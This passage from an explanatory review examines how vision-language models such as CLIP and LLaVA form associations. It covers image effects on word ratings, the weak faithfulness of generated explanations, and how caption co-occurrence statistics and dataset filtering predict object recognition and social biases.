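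GPT-4o, a 2024 model, therefore didn't fully use what it could identify when asked step by step. A schema for "romantic dinner" might list the light, the setting and how the couple behave towards each other, and a model that filled it in would be inferring the mood from a description. If anything, the method's success suggests that models don't normally work this way, because a model that already did would have less to gain. The benchmark names the concept in every question, so it doesn't test whether a model would identify a maze without being given the word.

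### When a photograph changes the word

An image can also make a model's judgments about a word less accurate. In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked five text-generating models to rate the concreteness of 2,082 words, with or without an image. The rating is for the word in general, so the image should make no difference. The table gives the typical error (root mean square error) compared with human ratings on the five-point scale. The photographs came from ImageNet and were chosen to match each word as closely as possible.

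| Model | Abstract words, no image | Abstract words, white image | Abstract words, photograph | Concrete words, no image | Concrete words, photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| InternVL3 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.77 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 1.14 | 0.82 |
| Pixtral | 1.56 | 0.70 | 1.30 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 1.91 | 1.87 | 1.87 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

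When Gemma 3, InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL rated how concrete words are, adding a photograph made them more accurate for concrete words and less accurate for abstract ones. Photographs tended to raise their ratings, as if a picture of something were evidence that the word is concrete. For example, Qwen2.5-VL rated "nature" 3 with a white image, close to the human mean of 2.92, but 5 with a photograph.

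In a related test, 50 people rated how easily 500 words evoke a mental image. Their ratings also rose when they saw a photograph, but without the same general loss of accuracy. Telling Qwen2.5-VL that the image might be irrelevant reduced some of its errors, mostly for words that are hard to picture, but made its ratings of concrete words somewhat less accurate.

This makes it harder to compare the dinner photograph with a list of its contents, because the photograph may change how the model treats the word "romantic" as well as show what is on the table. Jiang and colleagues found that even a white image can shift a model's ratings, so the question with an irrelevant photograph would be a fairer baseline than the question alone.

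### Why a stated reason is weak evidence

A model asked why it called the dinner romantic might answer that candlelight and closeness suggest intimacy. It generates this explanation the same way as any other text, by predicting what comes next given the picture, the question and its earlier answer. The usual training rewards explanations that resemble good human ones, but doesn't check them against the computation that produced the answer. Since people often cite candlelight when explaining why a scene is romantic, the model could do the same even if it had relied on the wine glasses.

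People's preference for the models' explanations in *AbsVis* is thus evidence of plausibility, not of faithfulness. Hoang and Hasan (2026), in *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning*, tried to measure the two separately. They asked models what would happen in a photograph if something changed, for example if a strong wind hit a row of beach umbrellas. In one test the models answered freely. In the other they first had to write a causal chain, such as "strong wind → force on umbrellas → umbrellas topple". With $T$ and $C$ as the average scores out of 10 for free answers and for chains, the abstraction gap is

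$$AG = \frac{T - C}{T}$$

On questions about how a scene would have differed under other circumstances, CogVLM2 scored 8.11 for its free answers but 1.37 for its chains, a relative gap of 0.83. Most of the eight models in the main comparison had gaps above 0.5, although LLaVA-NeXT's was only 0.03. Of two newer models, Qwen3-VL had a gap of 0.31 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost none, so not all text-generating models have this problem.

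Hoang and Hasan interpret a large gap as a sign that a model writes fluently without understanding causal structure. For some models, trouble with the requested format explains at least part of the gap. Only 1.6 per cent of CogVLM2's responses followed the format, while 81 per cent contained ordinary text and no chain. Replacing the arrows with commas didn't help the weakest models, which suggests the arrows alone weren't the problem. But letting Qwen-VL-Chat answer first and write the chain afterwards reduced its gap from 0.50 to 0.14.

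Even a perfect chain wouldn't show how the model reached its answer, because the chain is also generated text. The second test, which Hoang and Hasan call a measure of faithfulness, only measures whether a model can write a sensible causal structure. A model could write an excellent chain from "candle" to "soft light" to "romantic" and still give the same answer with the candle removed.

A reason written before the answer can influence it, since the model predicts the answer partly from the words already there. One test is to change the reason, for instance from "the couple lean towards each other" to "the couple ignore each other", and let the model continue. If it still answers "romantic", the reason had little effect. Testing a reason given after the answer requires changing the photograph instead. If the model cites the candle, but its probability of "yes" stays near 0.80 when a small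 lamp giving the same light replaces it, the answer did not depend on the candle itself.

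## How far learned associations follow the training data

If a contrastive model's scores approximate the PMI of image and caption, anyone with the captions should be able to roughly predict the model's associations. OpenAI hasn't published CLIP's captions, so most tests of this idea use LAION-400M and models trained on it. The evidence is strongest for objects, because researchers can count them in both pictures and captions.

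### How often a concept appears

In an early test of frequency alone, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five training datasets. An image-caption pair counted towards a concept only if the caption contained the word and an image-tagging model found the concept in the picture. CLIP's accuracy on a concept rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in the concept's frequency. For example, if going from 1,000 to 10,000 candle pictures adds five percentage points, the next five points take another 90,000 pictures.

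Models might do better on common concepts only because the training data contains more near-copies of the test images for those concepts. To check, the team removed the 50 million image-text pairs most similar to the test images from a set of 200 million and used a model trained on the rest. The model still did better on concepts that were more frequent in the training data.

### Which objects appear together

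How often candles appear in the training data affects how well a model recognises them, but not what it associates with them. Qu and Xie therefore measured how often pairs of words share a caption in LAION-400M, using PMI between two words instead of between an image and a caption. "Breakfast" and "banana" have a PMI of −17.9, and "rifle" and "muffin" have −23.0. These values are so low because the formula divides the counts by the number of words or word pairs, not by the number of captions. With about 19 added to correct for this, "breakfast" and "banana" occur together roughly three times as often as chance predicts, and "rifle" and "muffin" about a fiftieth as often. This correction is nearly the same for every pair, so it hardly affects the correlations.

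The main test used generated pictures:

1. Choose a pair of words in which one names an ImageNet category and the other, the accessory, doesn't.
2. Have a language model write a one-sentence caption that includes both.
3. Have an image generator draw the caption.
4. Ask a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M to choose the picture's ImageNet category.

Across 200,000 pairs, the correlation between pointwise mutual information (PMI) and accuracy was 0.97. Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the 5 per cent of pictures with the highest PMI than for the 5 per cent with the lowest. A much larger encoder reduced this gap only slightly, from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

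The correlation of 0.97 must be between PMI and average accuracy over groups of pictures with similar PMI, because CLIP is either right or wrong about a single picture. With accuracy around 40 per cent and a gap of 14 points, the correlation for single pictures would be about 0.1 at most. PMI therefore predicts the averages very well, but is a weak guide to whether CLIP will recognise the muffin in a particular picture.

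The image generator could also contribute to the effect, since it too learned from captioned pictures and may draw unusual combinations badly. Qu and Xie's second test largely avoids this problem by pasting a small picture of the accessory onto real ImageNet photographs, leaving the main object unchanged. The correlation fell to 0.75, but the gap was still 10 points, so an out-of-place object seems to make the main one harder for CLIP to recognise.

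Qu and Xie then fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet photographs with objects pasted onto them. On new photographs of this kind, the gap shrank from 10 points to 1. But on the generated pictures, this training made almost no difference compared with fine-tuning on unedited photographs. The model had apparently learned to ignore pasted objects without getting better at recognising things alongside unexpected objects.

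The effect also appears in text-generating models that use CLIP's image encoder. For LLaVA, the correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.70 on questions about text in pictures and 0.62 on open-ended questions about photographs, with gaps of 15 points on both. Here PMI was the average over all pairs of words in the question and its correct answer.

On questions whose correct answer was "yes", LLaVA said "yes" more often when the words in the question had a high PMI (r = 0.77). Qu and Xie interpret this as a bias towards "yes" whatever the picture shows. But the correlation excludes questions whose correct answer was "no", so better recognition of familiar combinations could also explain it. If Qu and Xie are right, a "yes" to "Is this a romantic dinner?" is weaker evidence about the photograph than a "yes" to "Is this a gloomy dinner?", because "romantic" and "dinner" presumably appear together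 in captions more often.

*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) seems to contradict Qu and Xie. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues tested CLIP models on photographs whose combination of objects never occurred in the training data. The models found the right photograph for a caption about as often as they did for familiar combinations. The geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies predicted success, so the prediction is the same for one object seen a million times and another seen 100 times as for two objects seen 10,000 times each. The team concludes that CLIP learns objects independently of one another.

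Both results can be true, because the two teams define an unusual combination differently. Wiedemer and colleagues count a combination as new if its objects never all appear together in the training data. A photograph of a candle, a cake, a dog and a bicycle can be new in this sense even if every pair in it is common. Their photographs also came from everyday collections, which contain few unusual pairs, such as a muffin on a rifle. Their results are good evidence that CLIP can handle new combinations of ordinary things, but they don't rule out that it does worse on pairs of objects that seldom appear together.

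### People and crime words in LAION-400M

A dataset's captions can also associate groups of people with praise or blame. To count such associations, Girrbach and colleagues used a detector to draw 277 million boxes around people in the 376 million LAION-400M image-text pairs still available when they collected the data. They discarded the smallest boxes, because apparent gender is hard to recognise in them, and used classifiers to label perceived gender and perceived race or ethnicity in the remaining 200 million.

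One person checked 200 of the images and found the boxes correct in 82.5 per cent. Another 10 per cent had a box around something that wasn't a person, and 7.5 per cent were missing a box. In the validation with two human annotators, the gender classifier never confused men with women, but it sometimes assigned a gender based on clothing where the annotators answered "unclear". For race and ethnicity, the classifier's labels matched the annotators' labels about as often as the annotators' labels matched each other.

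The team then selected all captions containing any of 63 crime-related words and compared the people in those pictures with the people in the whole dataset. The table shows the published percentages converted to multiples of chance and to pointwise mutual information (PMI).

| Perceived group | Times chance | PMI with crime words |
|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | 3.06 | 1.12 |
| men | 1.57 | 0.45 |
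| Black | 1.51 | 0.41 |
| Southeast Asian | 1.20 | 0.18 |
| Latino | 1.19 | 0.17 |
| South Asian | 1.13 | 0.12 |
| White | 0.78 | −0.25 |
| East Asian | 0.78 | −0.25 |

The tone of the captions followed a similar pattern. Excluding neutral captions, Girrbach and colleagues rated 33 per cent of captions of men as negative, compared with 21 per cent for women. The figure was highest for people perceived as Middle Eastern, at 40 per cent.

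When a caption contains a crime word, the person in the picture could be a suspect, a victim, a police officer or an actor. CLIP's training doesn't distinguish between these roles, so a caption about a victim can strengthen the same association as one about a suspect.

The figure for Middle Eastern people may be too high for another reason. To train the race and ethnicity classifier, the team collected pictures whose captions included the names of related countries and other related terms. If many of those captions came from war reporting, the classifier could have learned to treat uniforms and rubble as signs that someone is Middle Eastern. It would then label more people in pictures of violence as Middle Eastern. The team chose only pictures on which three other models agreed, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it if those models rely on the same cues.

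### Predicting gender associations from captions

Girrbach and colleagues next tested whether such counts predict what a model learns. Their main list contained 2,261 words for people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", that each occur at least 100 times in LAION-400M's captions. For each word $c$, they took the pictures whose captions contain it and kept those that show only women or only men. The word's gender association in the data is the share of these pictures that show women.

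For CLIP, they used a set $F$ of pictures of women and a set $M$ of pictures of men. The model's gender association for the word is

$$d(c) = \frac{\mathrm{mean}_{x \in F}\, s(x, c) - \mathrm{mean}_{x \in M}\, s(x, c)}{\mathrm{sd}_{x \in F \cup M}\, s(x, c)}$$

where $s$ is the similarity score. A positive value means that the word fits pictures of women better on average, and dividing by the standard deviation makes words with different score ranges comparable. The team then fitted a straight line that predicts $d(c)$ from the share in the data.

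For a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, the line explained between 57 and 71 per cent of the variance in $d(c)$, depending on the source of the pictures of women and men. It explained the most with pictures from LAION-400M itself. The pattern held for 12 CLIP models. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, the line explained 63 and 64 per cent of the variance in the share of women among 100 pictures generated for each word.

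These results are the basis for the claim that 60 to 70 per cent of the models' gender bias can be predicted from the data. The percentage is the share of the variation between words that the data predicts, not the size of any one word's bias. It also doesn't show whether a model exaggerates the associations in its data. If one model's associations were exactly twice as strong as another's for every word, a linear fit would explain the same percentage for both.

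The fit was worse for a second list, which includes more adjectives and other general words. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that these words often describe something other than a person. This is true of "romantic". The method also discards pictures that show both women and men, so it would leave out couples made up of a man and a woman and base its count for "romantic" on less typical pictures, such as portraits. The results for race and ethnicity were inconclusive because too few of the words occurred with pictures of non-white people.

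### Pleasant and unpleasant associations

Words such as "pleasant" are more like "romantic" and "beautiful" than job titles are, because they express an evaluation. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) measured associations with pleasant and unpleasant words and pictures in 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. One test measures whether flowers are closer than insects to pleasant words or pictures. Others compare musical instruments with weapons, European Americans with African Americans, women with men, and young people with old. The effect size is calculated much like $d(c)$ and is positive when the association is in the same direction as in studies of people.

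The effect went in the same direction as in humans in 79 per cent of the 3,406 combinations of model and test. It was large for flowers and instruments and smaller for groups of people. When the tests compared pictures of people with words, which is how people normally use CLIP, the average effects for race and age went in the opposite direction. CLIP therefore does not reproduce human attitudes towards some of the groups.

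A regression then estimated how much the training dataset, its size, the number of parameters and the type of network each contributed. Only the choice of dataset had a statistically significant effect. The baseline was models trained on CC12M, whose developers replaced people's names in captions with a generic word for a person. Effect sizes were 0.31 to 0.40 higher for seven other families of datasets and 0.61 higher for DFN, whose developers used a neural network to select the image-text pairs.

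Ghate and colleagues conclude that such filtering tends to increase social bias, but the regression pools all 26 tests, eight of which involve only flowers, insects, instruments and weapons. A filter that removes badly matched captions could make a model better at associating flowers with pleasant things, which would also raise the pooled figure. Models that did better on ordinary benchmarks did show stronger instrument and flower effects, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.56. Separate estimates for the tests about people would show how much of DFN's 0.61 is social bias.

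### More data or different data

Datasets differ in many ways, so comparing models trained on them doesn't show which difference matters. *Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) makes narrower comparisons of encoder size (two sizes), data source (OpenAI's data or LAION-400M) and dataset size (400 million or 2 billion LAION pairs). In the study, CLIP models chose descriptions for pictures of people, with separate tests for crime-related labels, warmth and competence. The study measures skew, the relative gap between two groups. If a model labels 12 per cent of one group as criminals and 8 per cent of another, the skew is 0.5.

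The paper says that the larger LAION dataset made the models more biased, but its results are mixed. Across two encoder sizes, two image collections and six measures, skew rose in 14 of 24 comparisons and fell in 10. The paper also says that replacing OpenAI's data with LAION-400M reduced gender skew and increased racial skew. But in its table, gender skew rose in 8 of 12 comparisons, while racial skew rose in 5, fell in 6 and stayed the same in 1.

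The figures also do not clearly support the title. On average, skew changed by 0.70 with a different encoder size, by 0.64 with a different data source and by 0.40 with more data. The measure is unstable too, because at most 13 per cent of the pictures received a crime-related label, and a few pictures can change the ratio a lot when a label is rare. Ghate and colleagues' finding about datasets is more reliable because it draws on many more models.

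More data didn't remove social associations in other comparisons either. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) found more hateful text in the captions of the 2-billion-pair LAION dataset than in those of LAION-400M. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) trained SigLIP models on up to 100 billion pairs and found that the association between gender and occupation didn't weaken when the data grew from 10 to 100 billion pairs. Models trained on raw web data also associated random ImageNet pictures more with the label "Male" than with "Female".

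Some associations may need a large dataset. Wolfe and colleagues compared 43 CLIP models on first impressions of faces. Only models trained on the largest dataset produced human-like impressions of traits such as trustworthiness. This fits the PMI account, since captions that mention trustworthiness are probably rare and a small dataset would contain too few to form a pattern.

### Emotion and clothing

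In *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested CLIP on standardised photographs of ten women showing anger, sadness, happiness or no emotion. The women wear a black shirt in half of the photographs and a black bra in the other half.

The team compared prompts that mention the emotion with prompts that don't. Anger was more closely associated with the clothed pictures in seven of nine CLIP models, and sadness in five, with effects as large as 1.37 and 1.61 standard deviations. A captioning system built on CLIP used emotion words less than half as often for the partly clothed women. These results show that a visible feature unrelated to a person's emotion can change how strongly a model associates the picture with an emotion word.

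Wolfe and colleagues also computed Grad-CAM maps. They say the maps show that CLIP focuses less on the face when a woman is partly clothed. The maps add little to the comparison between photographs. Grad-CAM is one of the weaker methods for CLIP, and a bright patch on the body wouldn't show that the body lowered the score for "angry". Covering everything below the neck in both pictures would be a better test. If the difference in scores disappeared, the clothing or bare skin would be the cause.

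The study attributes the bias to scraped web data, but it doesn't count how captions describe clothed and partly clothed women. One of the nine models was trained on LAION-400M and the other eight on OpenAI's data, so the bias isn't limited to one dataset. This is consistent with the bias coming from web captions but doesn't prove it. A link to captions is also unproven for the harmful neurons that OpenAI reported.

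### Why matching the data isn't proof of a cause

Across words, a model's associations can correlate with the training data even if the model didn't learn each word's association from that word's own captions. Suppose captions with "nurse" mostly go with pictures of women, and CLIP associates "nurse" with women. CLIP could have learned this from the "nurse" captions, or from captions with "hospital", "midwife" and "caring". All of these captions come from the same dataset, so the match alone doesn't show which ones CLIP learned the association from.

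LAION-400M is also a skewed sample of the web. Its creators kept only image-text pairs with a CLIP similarity score of at least 0.3, so an existing model's associations affected which data later models learned from. Suppose the web contains 500 candlelit dinners and 500 muddy campsites with "romantic" in their captions. If the filter keeps 60 per cent of the dinners and 20 per cent of the campsites, 300 dinners and 100 campsites remain. The filter alone has raised the dinners' share of "romantic" captions from 50 to 75 per cent.

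Even after CLIP filtering, the counts correctly describe what a LAION-trained model learned from. But the filtering makes it risky to blame the web or society for an association. It may also help explain why Qu and Xie's LAION counts predicted the accuracy of a LLaVA built on OpenAI's CLIP encoder. They attribute this to similar patterns in all large web collections, but a dataset filtered with CLIP should also reflect CLIP's own associations.

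Even an unfiltered collection would record what people choose to write, not how often things happen. News sites report crime more than uneventful days, and people who post about a pleasant but unromantic dinner seldom mention that it was unromantic. If CLIP gives the dinner photograph a high score for "romantic" because of the captions it was trained on, that score doesn't measure how romantic most candlelit dinners are.

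Several things could account for the 30 to 40 per cent of variance that Girrbach and colleagues' line leaves unexplained:

- **Indirect association.** A word can take on a gender association from other words that often accompany it. The team considers this likely but didn't model it.
- **A curved relationship.** Allowing for curves raised the explained share by only one to three percentage points.
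- **The model and its training.** The results were similar for all 12 CLIP models, so the choice among these models can't explain much. The effect of the training procedure would require training new ones.
- **Noise in the counts.** If only 25 single-gender pictures remain for a word, the share of women among them typically misses the true share by up to 10 percentage points. With true shares that vary by 20 points (one standard deviation) between words, no line could explain more than about 80 per cent of the variance. With 100 pictures per word, the limit would be 94 per cent.

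For abstract concepts, the evidence is even more indirect. Wiedemer and colleagues limited their study to tangible objects because they couldn't reliably count more abstract things, such as actions and styles, in pictures. Qu and Xie used a language model to remove words that are hard to visualise, such as "success". The studies of pleasantness and emotion do cover abstract words, but they compare trained models without counting how captions use those words.

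A researcher could test the PMI account on "romantic" by counting the captions that contain the word for each visible type of scene, without counting how many pictures are romantic. A tagging model could find candlelit dinners, beaches at sunset, office meetings and a few hundred other scenes. The researcher would then compute the PMI of "romantic" with each type of scene and correlate it with CLIP's average score for the word on new pictures of that type. This would make the evidence for "romantic" comparable to the evidence for "candle", though it would still be a correlation.

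### Changing the captions and training again

Testing whether particular captions cause an association requires changing those captions and retraining the model. Several of the experiments described here changed the training data, but for other purposes. Udandarao and colleagues removed 50 million pairs and ruled out one explanation for the effect of frequency. Qu and Xie showed that fine-tuning on new pictures can remove an effect of co-occurrence, at least for pictures similar to the new ones. The experiments with SigLIP models varied the amount of data, up to 100 billion pairs. None of these experiments changed how often an abstract word occurs with one kind of scene while keeping the rest of the data the same.

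Such an experiment is simple to design with the invented collection of 1,000,000 captions, which includes 1,000 for pictures of candlelit dinners. The word "romantic" occurs in 100 of the dinner captions and 1,900 others. One version of the data deletes the word from 80 of those 100 dinner captions. A control version deletes it from 80 of the 1,900 others, so "romantic" becomes equally rare in both versions. The pictures and all other words stay the same. The last column shows how an ideal model's similarity score for "romantic" on a candlelit dinner would change, with the scale $t$ at 100.

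| Version | "Romantic" in dinner captions | "Romantic" in all captions | PMI | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 100 | 2,000 | 3.91 | |
| deleted from 80 dinners | 20 | 1,920 | 2.34 | −0.016 |
| deleted from 80 others | 100 | 1,920 | 3.95 | less than +0.001 |

Two models trained on identical data can differ by chance, so one would train several models on each version of the data, starting from different random weights, and compare the averages. The test pictures should show dinners that weren't in the training data, and the score for "candle" should stay about the same across versions.

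If the score for "romantic" fell by about 0.016 only in the first altered version, the deleted words would have been a cause of the association. A smaller drop would suggest that part of the association comes from elsewhere, since a real model also learns from similar words and pictures. A further version could also delete "anniversary", "love" and "intimate" from the same 80 captions. Any additional drop would measure the indirect association that Girrbach and colleagues suspect but could not isolate.
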